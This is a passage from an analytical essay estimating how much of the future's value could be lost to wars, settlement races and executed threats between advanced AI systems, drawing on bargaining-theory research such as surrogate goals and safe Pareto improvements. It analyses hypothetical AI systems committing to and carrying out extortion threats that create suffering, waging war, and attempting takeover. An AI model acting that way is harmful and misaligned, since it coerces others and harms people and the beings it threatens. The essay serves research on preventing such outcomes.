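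Survivors may be able to recover some of this loss. Sandberg calculates that over a billion light-years, a probe that leaves a year late can make up the time by travelling faster by about a billionth of the speed of light. If the survivors of a war spend the extra century designing better probes, they might still reach the nearer galaxies on time, though not the galaxies that only light could have reached.

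Extinction is a much larger concern than delay. If a war has even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone and leaving no worthwhile successor, the expected loss from extinction is 50 times the loss from a century's delay. Goldstein gives a reason to fear that such a war would be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes agree to spare cities, civilians or prisoners because each side has its own to protect. AI systems may not have cities or civilians, so humans would have nothing equivalent to spare in return. In a war between two AI systems, humans might have no one fighting for them.

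If people survive a war, its most important effect is probably on who controls space afterwards. Sandberg finds that if two groups start from the same place and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources can reach every destination first by sending probes of the same mass to the same targets and using its extra resources to make them faster. A modest advantage on Earth could therefore let one group own almost every galaxy.

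This creates a commitment problem of the kind Fearon describes. Suppose the weaker side has a 40% chance of winning a war on Earth, and fighting would lose it the equivalent of 10% of the disputed resources. It can then expect a net 30% from war and almost nothing from a race into space. Unless the stronger side can bind itself to share, the weaker side does better to attack before the first launch. War may therefore be most tempting while the ownership of all the galaxies is undecided, even though almost none of them are at physical risk.

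### War between settled galaxies

After settlement, a war could affect far more resources, but it may also be much harder to win, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suggested in 2025. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, made the case in more detail in 2026, drawing on an AI researcher's analysis. He imagines two civilisations in neighbouring galaxies 2.5 million light-years apart. Each fills its galaxy, uses the energy of all its stars and has invented everything that physics allows.

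The attacker has three main weapons. The first is a laser beam. If all the stars of a galaxy powered a single beam, it might deliver 10³⁵ watts to a planet-sized target. Blowing the Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, so the beam would do it in about a thousandth of a second. The target would have no warning, because no signal can travel faster than light. But the attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars move predictably over that time, but habitats that change course at random could be almost anywhere by then.

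The second weapon is a projectile that travels at close to the speed of light and can steer towards its target as it approaches. A projectile launched at 90% of the speed of light would arrive roughly 250,000 years after the light from its launch, which gives the defender time to react. The defender can use a laser to push it slightly off course so that it misses, without having to destroy it. The push takes far less energy than the launch.

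The third is an invasion fleet. The ships have to carry whatever they use to brake, and their exhaust as they slow down would make them visible for thousands of years. By Sandberg's formula, a ship with a perfect engine travelling at 87% of the speed of light needs a total mass 3.7 times that of its payload to be able to stop. On arrival, the fleet would be millions of years from its own supplies and facing an enemy with industry close by.

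Wiblin concludes that a conqueror would almost certainly use up more resources than it gained. Even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would make more by using its own galaxy in peace. He expects whoever settles a galaxy first to keep it, and he expects few of the universe's resources to be wasted in the long run.

This argument has important exceptions. A civilisation that clusters around its stars could suffer terrible losses in a surprise attack. An attacker that values destruction for its own sake will not be deterred by the resources an attack would use up. Self-replicating machines that get past the defences can build weapons inside the galaxy, where their information is much less out of date. The advantage of defence is also smaller over shorter distances, so factions that share a galaxy might be more evenly matched than two galaxies. The argument also assumes that known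 physics is complete enough to rule out faster-than-light travel, and that neither side has a decisive technological lead.

If 20 billion galaxies are within reach, even a total war between two of them would destroy only one ten-billionth of all resources. Fighting has to be widespread for w to be large. If 1% of galaxies went to war and lost 30% of their resources, w would be 0.003. For w to reach 0.1, a fifth of all galaxies would have to lose half their resources.

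Defence in peacetime could waste more value than that. Wiblin describes a well-defended civilisation that pulls hydrogen out of its stars and spreads it among billions of moving habitats. He says this is somewhat less energy-efficient than building around the stars, but doesn't estimate the difference. If every galaxy gave up 5% of its output to stay hard to hit, w would be 0.05 even if no one ever attacked.

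Sandberg also mentions that a defender could deter an invader by threatening to burn its own resources rather than let the invader have them. An invader that believes the threat has no reason to come, unless it wants something other than resources. If it comes anyway and the defender carries out the threat, everything in dispute is destroyed.

### The race to settle

Rivals who never fight could still waste resources by racing each other to unclaimed galaxies. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled settlers who send "seeds" to places with usable resources, such as stars. Each seed that lands grows a colony, which launches its own seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in unsettled places, so whoever reaches a place first keeps it.

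After enough generations, the settlers at the frontier will be the ones who did whatever kept them there, because colonies that stop to build something lasting fall behind. Hanson finds that at a stable frontier, on average only one of the seeds a colony launches survives to found another colony, so almost all of the colony's rapid growth goes into seeds that fail.

Hanson's model predicts that such a race leaves large regions full of unused resources. He does not estimate the share that gets burned, although the paper's title suggests it is most of the universe's resources and readers often take the paper to argue this. He compares the race to a wildfire that leaves "slow-burning trunks mostly untouched". The settlers take whatever supports fast growth and ignore projects that take a long time to yield a return, such as collecting most of a star's light.

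Unused resources are still a loss if nobody ever comes back for them. Hanson thinks slower waves of settlers with different preferences might follow the first. If a second wave travelled at 79% of the speed of the first, it would cover about half the volume, because 0.79 cubed is 0.49. If the first wave created nothing of value and the second used everything it reached well, about half of the potential value would be lost. At 95% of the speed, it would cover 86% of the volume and the loss would be about 14%. In this model, the resources the racers leave unused may account for more of the loss than the resources they burn.

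Sandberg doubts that a race would need so many generations. He argues that a civilisation could send self-replicating probes directly to every reachable galaxy using a small fraction of one solar system's resources. With few generations between the first launch and the last landing, competition would have little opportunity to select for settlers who care only about the frontier.

He also shows that the gains from extra speed soon become small. If a civilisation turns a share f of its mass into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them, the probes travel at √(1 − f²) times the speed of light. They reach 87% of the speed of light if half the mass becomes probes, 99.5% if a tenth does, and 99.995% if a hundredth does. Going from a tenth to a hundredth leaves the civilisation with a tenth as many probes and shortens a journey of a billion light-years by only about 5 million years,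 or 0.5%.

In a race, however, arriving slightly earlier can win a whole galaxy, so diminishing returns would not stop rivals from putting more resources into speed. Gas and dust set a firmer limit on speed. At about 99.7% of the speed of light, collisions with interstellar gas would heat a one-metre cube to the melting point of iron. Better shapes and shielding raise the limit but don't remove it.

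By Sandberg's figures, the mass and energy of one solar system could send more than five million kilograms of probes towards every star in the reachable universe at 96% of the speed of light. He also considers probes so fast that the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang would obstruct them. Launching these would take resources from about 100 million times the volume needed for ordinary fast probes. If one solar system is enough for the ordinary probes, the faster ones would use about 100 million solar systems, or 10⁻¹⁴ of those in the reachable universe.

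Once both sides reach the speed limit, they can improve their chances only by sending more probes, which Sandberg compares to buying lottery tickets. In a simple model, two rivals compete for a galaxy worth 1, and each one's chance of getting it equals its share of all the probes sent. If one rival spends y on probes, the other does best by spending the x that maximises x / (x + y) − x. When both do this, each spends a quarter of the galaxy's value, so together they use up half of it. With ten rivals, the total rises to 90%.

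But rivals can use only the resources they already have. Two groups that start in one solar system might use up everything they own in a race for 20 billion galaxies, and w would still be tiny. For w to approach 0.5, most settled galaxies would have to spend a large share of their resources on contests for the next ones, and be able to release a galaxy's energy in time to affect those contests. Settlers near the edge of the reachable universe would have no further galaxies to compete for. If each jump covered a fifth of the distance to the edge, about half of all resources would lie within the last jump and so would not be spent on the race.

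Sandberg warns that settlement could do harm even though launches use few resources. He cites an argument that resources could be worth up to 10³⁰ times as much in the far future as they are now, because computing will need far less energy once the universe has cooled. An owner who expects to be robbed has a reason to use everything immediately. If fear of conflict made most owners do this, w could be close to 1 even if nobody fought. Wiblin's argument about defence is a reason to expect less of this, since owners who can protect their resources can wait to use them.

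The outcome may depend on what people and AI systems agree on before they spread out. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson argues that our descendants' behavior will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Sandberg expects major waste if settlers lose contact before setting good ground rules. A war on Earth could contribute to that waste by destroying the trust or institutions needed to agree on such rules.

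### How large could w be?

The ranges below are illustrative. The largest ones depend on invented shares and simple models rather than on forecasts.

| Scenario | Range of w | What the range depends on |
|---|---|---|
| War on Earth, followed by recovery | Up to 10⁻²² destroyed, plus the equivalent of 2 × 10⁻⁸ for a century's delay | Survivors go on to settle space |
| War between well-defended galaxies | 0 to 0.01 | Conquest costs more than it gains, so few galaxies fight |
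| Peace with heavy defences | 0 to 0.1 | How much output settlers give up to stay safe |
| Attacks on unprepared galaxies, or by attackers who want destruction | 0.1 to 0.5 | Between a fifth and all of the galaxies lose half their resources |
| Race decided by the first launches | Below 10⁻¹⁴ | Probes can reach distant galaxies directly |
| Race repeated from galaxy to galaxy | 0.1 to 0.9 | Settlers can burn most of a galaxy in time to compete for the next |
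| Resources used early for fear of theft | Up to nearly 1 | Resources are worth far more later, and owners can't protect them |

Small values of w have better support from physics than large ones, although the case for defence relies on engineering that nobody has tried. With a baseline of 0.1, the loss is 0.0003 if w is 0.003 and 0.05 if w is 0.5. A war on Earth that killed everyone, or that put a system with worthless goals in control of space, would lose the full 0.1 while destroying almost none of the universe's resources.

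## How can carried-out threats make the future worse than extinction?

Carried-out threats can make the future worse than extinction because threats can give an AI system a reason to create suffering on a vast scale. A system that is indifferent to suffering would otherwise have no motive to create it, but the prospect of suffering becomes useful to that system if somebody else would make concessions to prevent it. Ordinary fighting can reduce the future's value to 0, but it gives nobody much reason to push it lower, and a universe full of burned resources is no worse than an empty one.

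### How a threat differs from a trade or a war

*Convergence and Compromise* (Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, 2025), an essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series, gives an example. Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals, and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources. If he gives in, she will use the resources for things he considers worthless. If he refuses, she may carry out the threat. Either way, Bob will probably think the world would be better if he had never had to deal with Alice.

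In an ordinary trade, by contrast, both sides expect to gain, and both agree that the contract enforcing it makes the world no worse.

*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, an essay on extortion, gives an example in which a threatener and a target each start with 10,000 units. If the target gives in, the threatener ends up with 11,000 and the target with 9,000. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the threatener ends up with 9,500 and the target with 0, which is the worst outcome for both. If a unit is worth the same to each side, giving in only transfers 1,000 units, while carrying out the threat destroys 10,500 of their combined 20,000.

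Suffering in a war is mostly a side effect, and side effects rarely come close to the worst possible use of resources, because no one chooses them for how bad they are. A threatener deliberately looks for what someone dreads most, so carrying out the threat might come very close to that worst use.

Alice could instead threaten to destroy something Bob values, or to withhold something good. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry less about these threats, because Alice can usually put more pressure on Bob by threatening to cause harm, without sacrificing any more herself. Carrying out a threat to destroy or withhold also loses less value, because resources that Alice wastes fall in value only to 0, as they would in a war. Suppose those resources would otherwise have gone to uses a tenth as good as the best. Using them for something as bad as the best use is good would lose eleven times as much value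 as wasting them.

Threats do damage when people carry them out, and when targets give something up to prevent that. Some threats do good, such as the threat of prison for theft. If it works, nobody steals and nobody goes to prison.

### Why would anyone carry out a threat?

Once the target has refused, the threatener gains nothing by carrying out the threat. In the numerical example, it would keep 10,000 units if it backed down and only 9,500 if it carried out the threat. A target who expects the threatener to back down will refuse, and a threatener who expects a refusal has no reason to make the threat. If nobody could make binding commitments, and everyone understood this, there would be few threats.

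AI systems may be able to bind themselves to future actions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that commitments that let agents trust each other's promises can also make their threats credible. A threatener might therefore bind itself to punish a refusal before it knows whether the target will refuse.

Each side has a reason to exaggerate its resolve, as rivals do before a war, so a target might mistake a real commitment for a bluff, or a threatener might expect a stubborn target to give in. A threatener with many targets might carry out a threat even without such a mistake. If it expects nine out of ten to give in, it may accept that it will have to carry out the threat against the tenth.

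Two agents can also end up carrying out threats because each made commitments without knowing the other's. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni) describes two AIs that each settle a dispute by following a program, which determines what the AI demands and what it will do if bargaining fails. Before bargaining, each AI can commit to limits on its program, try to learn what the other has committed to, or spend time preparing. Bargaining begins once each knows the other's program, but by then they may have made incompatible commitments.

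Suppose a target binds itself never to give in, hoping to discourage threats, while a threatener binds itself to punish every refusal, hoping for compliance. Either commitment might have worked if the other side had learned of it before making its own. If neither side did, the threatener now has to inflict a harm it never wanted to inflict. The two AIs that each demanded 60% of a resource had the same problem.

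The AIs could avoid this with conditional programs, such as a threatener's program that makes no threats against a target already committed to refusing. DiGiovanni's model allows for them, but it doesn't assume that the AIs predict each other's commitments accurately. An AI might avoid finding out what its rival has done so that the rival can't influence it. If both do this, they stay ignorant of each other's commitments for longer. The model assumes that neither side has private information of the kind Fearon described, so a threat could be carried out even if both sides knew perfectly how strong the other was and what each would lose in a conflict.

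The model covers only two agents at a time and leaves out reputation, which can make carrying out a threat worthwhile when other agents are watching. A threatener that backs down may find that later targets ignore it, and a target that gives in may attract more threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions the United States, which has a public policy of never giving in. Announcing such a policy makes it easier to believe, because whoever announces it would lose credibility by breaking it. Both sides may then accept a terrible outcome now to protect their position later. This requires a later rival who will hear about it, and two AIs that owned the whole accessible universe between them would have none.

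Finally, a threat can be carried out by mistake. A commitment may be credible only if no human can stop it, which gives people a reason to hand the decision to an AI. The AI might then wrongly conclude that the target has defied the threat. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of a false alarm in a nuclear submarine's warning system.

Very intelligent AIs may well avoid carried-out threats if they can read each other's code before either commits. A threatener could then see that a target would reliably refuse to give in, and that it would only lose by threatening it. The argument is weaker if an AI has to commit early or meets rivals whose designs it can't inspect. *Research priorities for preventing threats* lists several of these issues as open questions, including whether advanced AI could bind itself to carry out threats and how far a commitment to refuse would protect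 a target.

### How much value does an executed threat destroy?

Let t be the share of all resources that goes to executed threats. Let r be the harm-to-benefit ratio, which is how much disvalue a unit of resources creates when someone uses it to cause harm, relative to the value it creates in its best use. If r is 1, the harm is as bad as the best use is good. Assume that the remaining resources, 1 − t, go to the same mix of uses as in the baseline. The future is then worth

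(1 − t)b − tr.

Subtracting this from b gives the loss:

t(b + r).

The future is worse than an empty universe when

t > b / (b + r).

A takeover that leaves the future with zero value loses exactly b, so executed threats become worse than such a takeover at the same t.

| Baseline b | Ratio r | Share of resources at which the future falls to 0 | Value of the future if t is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
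| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.98 |
| 1 | 100 | About 1% | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1 | About 9% | 0.089 |
| 0.1 | 100 | About 0.1% | −0.901 |

The values in the last column for a baseline of 1 match a calculation by Moorhouse and MacAskill, which assumes that executed threats take up 1% of all resources. If goods and bads weigh equally, even the worst threats reduce the future's value by only 2 percentage points, but if bads weigh 100 times as much, the future's value is certain to be negative. The rows for a baseline of 0.1 apply the same formula and are illustrative.

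A lower baseline, b, makes it easier for the future's value to fall below 0, because there is less good to cancel out. According to Forethought, MacAskill now puts the value of a future in which humanity survives at 5–10% of the best feasible one. If r is 1, executed threats would have to take up between 5% and 9% of all resources to cancel out that value. A tenfold drop in b lowers this threshold as much as a tenfold rise in r.

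These are shares of everything within reach, so they are enormous in absolute terms. Nine per cent of 20 billion galaxies, for example, is 1.8 billion. A threat carried out within a single solar system could cause more suffering than has ever existed on Earth and still barely change the value of the future, if value is proportional to resources. Even a threat that consumed a whole galaxy would need an r of about 2 billion to cancel out a baseline of 0.1.

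The formula also assumes that the resources spent on harm would otherwise have been used about as well as average. If the threatener would have wasted them anyway, then with b at 0.1 and r at 1, the future's value falls to 0 when t reaches 10%, slightly above the 9% in the table. If they would have gone to the best possible use, the threshold falls to 5%. When the baseline is low, this assumption matters much less than the value of r.

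### Is suffering cheaper to produce than happiness?

The ratio r depends on how much suffering the same resources can produce compared with happiness, which is a physical question, and on how much weight suffering should get, which is a moral one. If resources could produce twice as much suffering as happiness, and suffering counted five times as much, r would be 10.

Carl Shulman discusses the physical question in a blog post, *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012). He imagines a civilisation with computing hardware designed to produce conscious experiences. "Hedonium" produces as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and "dolorium" produces as much pain as possible. Let H be the pleasure hedonium produces and D the pain dolorium produces, both per joule. For someone who thinks only pleasure and pain matter, the physical part of r is D / H.

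Shulman expects by default that D equals H, so that the physical part of r is 1. He thinks intense pleasure and intense pain would require similar features in a mind, such as connections to memory, decision-making and conscious reflection. Pain may seem stronger to us because human pain is often stronger than human pleasure. An animal loses far more offspring from a deadly injury than it gains from one mating, so evolution would tend to make the injury feel worse than the mating feels good. People who built hedonium could set pleasure to its maximum.

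*Hedonic asymmetries* (Christiano, 2020) makes a related argument. An animal that underestimates its rewards can usually cope, but one that overestimates them may chase rewards that don't exist and run into real dangers. Evolution therefore made pleasure hard to get through shortcuts, for example by making us bored or put off by pleasures that seem meaningless. This makes extreme happiness hard to produce in creatures like us, but not necessarily in minds that didn't evolve.

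In a comment on Shulman's post, the writer Gwern objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so we might expect more mental states to be painful than pleasant. Stimulating a nerve is enough to cause horrific pain, whereas pleasure is difficult to induce. If pain goes with disorder and pleasure with order, pleasure should take more energy to create and maintain. Shulman replied that evolution tied pain to damage because damage is easy to detect and useful to avoid, and that artificial minds don't need the same connection.

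Gwern answered that some minds have goals for the world around them and accurate information about it. Such a mind is satisfied only if the world is arranged as it wants, and arranging a world well takes more work than letting it fall into disorder. Hedonium avoids this problem because it could feel blissful without knowing anything about its surroundings. But if the best lives also require real achievements and friendships, producing them could take far more resources than producing agony. On such views, r could be above 1 even if D equals H.

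Knutsson (2017) doubts that it makes sense to compare the energy needed to produce a unit of pleasure with the energy needed to produce a unit of pain, because it's so unclear what these units are. He likens this to asking whether a unit of fear takes more energy to produce than a unit of pride. One proposal is to count the smallest differences in feeling a subject can notice. But hardware designed to produce as many of these differences as possible might not suffer in any way we would recognise as severe.

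Knutsson also points out that D and H measure amounts per joule, not intensity. Hardware could reach a high total by producing huge numbers of mild experiences. D could therefore equal H even if the worst pain were much more intense than the greatest pleasure. This matters for threats because the target might dread a few unbearable experiences more than a larger total of mild ones.

He also says that energy efficiency leaves out the effort of inventing the hardware, which may be lower for dolorium. But a civilisation would need to invent the hardware only once and could then copy the design across galaxies, so that effort would hardly affect r on a cosmic scale. It might have more influence on whether anyone builds dolorium at all.

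Magnus Vinding objects in *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* (Center for Reducing Suffering) that Shulman never justifies his assumption of symmetry. Vinding takes seriously some Epicurean views on which the best possible experience is the absence of pain. If they are right, there is no positive amount of pleasure to weigh against pain, and we can't calculate D / H.

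Vinding adds that extreme suffering seems to have helped animals survive, so it may also persist in future beings that have to compete. This is a reason to worry about suffering as a by-product of competition, but it has less bearing on threats, because a threatener could design the suffering whether or not competition favoured it.

A physical ratio of 1 is therefore a reasonable starting guess, but the symmetry behind it is an assumption. The arguments for a higher ratio are at least as speculative, and none supports a particular number.

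### What share of resources could go to threats?

Even if we knew r, we would still need to know t, and we have no reliable estimate of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill write that there is very little public work on threats, partly because learning about the subject can sometimes make threats more likely. Researchers are therefore reluctant to share what they find. Moorhouse and MacAskill also say they haven't studied the issue closely, despite its importance. The lack of public estimates is a poor reason to think the risk is small.

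An invented example shows how much the loss could vary with r. Suppose that agents who make threats own a tenth of all resources, set aside a tenth of those to back up their threats, and end up using a tenth of what they set aside to carry them out. Then t is 0.1%. With a baseline of 0.1, the loss is 0.0011 if r is 1, or about 1% of the baseline. If r is 100, the loss is slightly more than 0.1, which is more than the future's whole value.

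But t might not stay the same as r rose. If suffering takes fewer resources to produce, a threatener can threaten the same amount of it with fewer resources. If r were 100 times as high and threateners used a hundredth of the resources, the total harm wouldn't change. They might instead make bigger threats, or more of them. *Research priorities for preventing threats* includes the question of how a threatener would choose between a big threat and a small one, and the loss could depend on that choice as much as on r.

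The harm also depends on what the target cares about. Threats are most dangerous when the target cares about something that matters, such as suffering. If an AI cares only about paperclips, a rival might threaten to melt them. Carrying out that threat would waste some resources but do nothing most people consider terrible. A target could exploit this by adopting a surrogate goal, a substitute concern that draws threats away from what it really values.

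Hedonic Treader, a commenter on Shulman's post, concludes that extreme bliss and extreme torture are likely to occur in the same futures. When powerful groups care about happiness and suffering, their rivals have a reason to threaten torture. If no powerful group cares, nobody will produce much bliss, and torture is useless as a threat. If this is right, executed threats would do most of their damage in futures that had a real chance of going well. After a takeover by an AI that cares only about paperclips, there might be nobody left who would make concessions to prevent suffering.

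Hedonic Treader also expects strong competition to keep both bliss and torture rare, because groups that devote their resources to survival and reproduction will outgrow groups that use them for anything else. This is a reason to expect a low t in a future without much coordination, though a weaker one if a threat can win resources that help the threatener grow.

Even a small chance of a large t could matter. Suppose there is a 1% chance that half of all resources go to executed threats, and that the baseline is 0.1. If r is 1, the expected loss is 0.0055, or about a twentieth of the baseline. If r is 100, the loss is about 0.5, or five times the baseline. This is why Moorhouse and MacAskill think that small risks of executed threats can eliminate much of the expected value of a future in which groups with different values bargain.

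### When the target pays

A successful threat isn't carried out, but it moves resources from the target to the threatener. The loss is the share of resources that changes hands, multiplied by how much better the target would have used it. No value is lost if both would have used the resources equally well, even if the transfer is unfair, and the future improves if the threatener would have used them better.

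Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, which gives some reason to expect threats to transfer resources away from them. If so, they would hand over resources under threat without ever demanding any, and could lose most of what they have even if nobody carried out a threat.

Suppose one group owns a tenth of all resources and puts them to the best possible use, while everyone else's resources lie idle. The baseline value of the future is then 0.1. If the group gives up four-fifths of its resources to threateners who leave them idle, that value falls to 0.02. Nobody has suffered, but the loss of 0.08 is four-fifths of what a takeover would destroy. With an r of 1, executed threats would have to consume about 7% of all resources to do as much damage.

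Giving in to extortion can't push the future below 0 unless the threatener uses its gains to cause harm. A target that cares about the future may therefore prefer to hand over the resources, particularly if r is high, because refusing could lead to something far worse than losing them. But if others learn that the target gives in, they have a reason to threaten it too. How an agent should respond depends partly on its theory of rational choice, and Moorhouse and MacAskill note that some theories leave agents more vulnerable to threats than others.

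Legal systems already prohibit many threats, especially threats of violence, and most recognise that people can sign contracts under duress. But blackmail laws usually apply only to serious harms. A man who asks a friend for money because he will be sad without it commits no crime, even if the thought of his sadness distresses her. Moorhouse and MacAskill say no legal system has yet drawn a line that rules out value-destroying threats, which suggests that an objective line might be very hard to draw. They also doubt that groups with different values would all accept a law that reliably prevented such threats, or that the law would last. Groups that expected to gain from threats would have a reason to oppose it.

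## Do better bargaining or successful alignment reduce these losses?

A natural objection to worrying about wars and executed threats is that capable AI systems would avoid them, because they destroy things both sides could have used. Fearon argues that there is usually a deal both sides prefer to war, and an AI that can send probes across a billion light-years should be able to find one.

Finding acceptable deals is easier than settling on one, because each side prefers a different deal. Stefan Torges argues in a 2021 study for the Center on Long-Term Risk that more intelligence doesn't remove this problem. Two highly intelligent negotiators can have different but defensible ideas of a fair split, and each may refuse anything less to keep others from exploiting it.

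Torges cites experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects, with a rejection leaving both with nothing. Average offers from Western university students were usually 42–48%, while those across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Someone who learned to offer 25% could easily meet someone who learned to reject anything under 40%. AI systems that different companies train separately could be mismatched in the same way. If the systems try to agree first on a rule for choosing a deal, each rule favours one of them, so they face the same dispute over which rule to use. Torges grants that advanced systems might reason their way to principles both can accept, but he doubts that training is guaranteed to produce such systems.

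Being able to read each other's code isn't enough to prevent these losses either. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes two AI assistants that arrange a meeting for their owners. The first slot is worth 3 to one owner and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants pick different slots, the meeting doesn't happen and both owners get 0. Each assistant submits a program that can respond to the other's code, but must choose it before seeing the other's program. If each expects the other's program to give way to an unconditional demand, each does best to demand its owner's preferred slot unconditionally. The meeting then never happens, because both assistants reasoned correctly from wrong guesses about each other's programs.

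### Simulated wars

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair or what would have happened otherwise. They make the same demands they would have made without the change, and alter only what happens when those demands are incompatible.

One version is simulated conflict, in which, if bargaining fails, the agents simulate the war they would have fought and honour the result. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a historical precedent, though the comparison is imperfect.

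In the earlier example, two AIs can each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource worth 1, and each can expect 0.35 from a real war. If they simulate the war instead, at the same even odds, the winner still takes everything but nothing is destroyed, so each can expect 0.5. If each AI locks in its demand two-thirds of the time, as before, its average payoff rises from 0.43 to 0.5, and they avoid losing the 13% of the resource that war destroyed on average.

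A lottery with the right odds would work as well as a simulation if the two sides agreed on the odds, but a simulation can work even if they don't. In the earlier example of a secret weapon, A expected 0.7 from a real war and B expected 0.35, so no fixed division satisfied both. An accurate simulation avoids the costs of fighting, so A expects 0.8 from it and B expects 0.5, and both prefer it to war. But for the simulation to be accurate, A has to include its secret weapon without teaching B how to defeat it. The loser also has to hand over the resource while it still has an army.

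The substitute for war can itself be a less destructive conflict. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor AI. One demands a 50% share for its own values, and the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. They could keep both demands and agree that, if talks fail, each will attempt a takeover without using the device. One may still seize control by force, but both avoid the worst outcome.

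### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is meant to make executed threats less harmful. The AI comes to care about something unimportant slightly more than it cares about what it wants to protect, so that threatening the unimportant thing works better. Suppose an AI that cares about suffering also comes to hate large aluminium cubes. A rival that would have threatened to create suffering minds can now threaten to build cubes instead. If the AI refuses to give in and the rival carries out the threat, the rival builds cubes rather than creating suffering minds.

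In the invented payoffs below, a threatener demands 10 units. The target's column measures value only by the target's original values, so the cubes score 0.

| Outcome | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Target gives in | +10 | −10 |
| Target refuses and the threatener creates suffering | −5 | −100 |
| Target refuses and the threatener builds cubes | −4 | 0 |

Suppose the target gives in nine times out of ten, whichever threat it faces. If the threatener threatens suffering, it gains 8.5 on average and the target loses 19. If it threatens to build cubes instead, it gains 8.6 and the target loses 9. The threatener switches to cubes because they take slightly fewer resources to make than suffering does, and both sides are better off.

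Surrogate goals can greatly reduce the loss from executed threats. That loss is t(b + r), but it falls to tb if the threatener's resources go to cubes and are merely wasted. With t at 1%, b at 0.1 and r at 100, the loss falls from about 1 to 0.001. Partial success helps much less. If a tenth of the resources still went to suffering, the loss would be about 0.1, as much as a takeover destroys. Surrogate goals also don't reduce losses from successful extortion, so the target in the example still hands over 10 units nine times out of ten.

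This works only if the threatener believes the target would give in as readily to prevent cubes as to prevent suffering. If it suspects the target is only pretending to care about cubes, it will go back to the original threat. A threatener that wants the target to suffer for its own sake has no reason to switch to threatening cubes. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) suggests testing whether today's language models can adopt surrogate goals and keep them when they modify themselves or design successors. It also lists as an open question when such goals would be credible, particularly while humans still have a say.

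### Promises that outsiders can check

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, point out that a representative's decision-making must be highly transparent for others to tell that it really acts on an altered goal. They propose a "token game", which needs only promises whose breach others can observe. The parties first promise what they will do in the real dispute for each possible combination of choices in the game. They then write their choices on slips of paper and reveal them together.

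*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example in which two players in a game of Chicken can each dare or swerve.

| Choices | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
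| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every token payoff is half the original payoff plus 2.5. The extra value comes from a move that gives the first player 8 and the second nothing, so the second player would never make it unpaid. The players promise to use that move and share the 8. If both slips say "dare", they randomise between a real collision, with probability 5/12, and both swerving.

Because all the payoffs change by the same rule, neither player has a new reason to be bolder or more timid. If they play the token game as they would have played the original, neither ends up worse off. In randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that allowing payments between players makes such improvements substantially more common. Enforcement is the weak point for AI systems. A company that breaks its promise can be punished in court or lose its reputation, but those penalties may do little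 to deter an AI that is about to control a galaxy.

### A floor at full surrender

Even if safe Pareto improvements would help both sides, each side might insist on a different one. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé offer a partial solution, in which each side uses a program that can renegotiate. Each program first works out what would happen if both sides stuck to their original strategies. If the result is wasteful, each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept instead, all at least as good for both sides as the original result. If the two sets overlap, the programs choose one of the best outcomes they have in common. If they don't, both sides follow their original strategies.

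Each side can safely offer outcomes that leave its rival no better off than if the rival had surrendered completely. A more generous offer might lead the rival to bargain harder, but a rival gains nothing by provoking a clash to get an outcome as bad as surrender. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, each agent has no reason to leave such outcomes out of the set it offers. When both agents include them, neither ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything. In the scheduling example, each owner is guaranteed at least 1.

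The guarantee could prevent a great deal of damage from threats. In the earlier extortion example, each side starts with 10,000 units. An outcome is efficient if neither side can do better without the other doing worse. The threatener's worst efficient outcome is to make no threat and keep 10,000, and the target's is to give in and keep 9,000. Renegotiation therefore guarantees the two sides at least 19,000 units in total, so at most 1,000 are wasted instead of 10,500.

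The guarantee does much less to prevent ordinary wars. In the dispute over a resource worth 1, complete surrender means getting 0, and each AI can expect 0.35 from war. War is better than surrender, so the guarantee doesn't rule it out. If each AI's losses from fighting were 0.6, each could expect −0.1 from war, and the guarantee would raise both to at least 0. But an outcome in which both get 0 could still waste the entire resource. The guarantee is most useful against outcomes below zero on the value scale, provided the agents themselves dislike those outcomes.

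DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that agents choose their programs independently, can read each other's code exactly, and know how much every outcome is worth to everyone. The agents must also be certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate, and must choose to renegotiate when they expect to do equally well either way.

DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the argument still holds without the assumption that agents commit simultaneously, though he says this needs checking. He is more worried that agents might punish anyone known to use safe Pareto improvements by bargaining harder against them, without examining their program. Lukas Finnveden pointed out a flaw in the published procedure. It offers its fallback outcome unconditionally, so a rival has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. The likely fix is to make the offer only to rivals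 that don't do this, but DiGiovanni hasn't yet confirmed that it works.

### How early commitments could get in the way

DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but he doesn't think this is overwhelmingly likely. He worries that people or early AI systems will rule out these improvements before anyone has thought them through.

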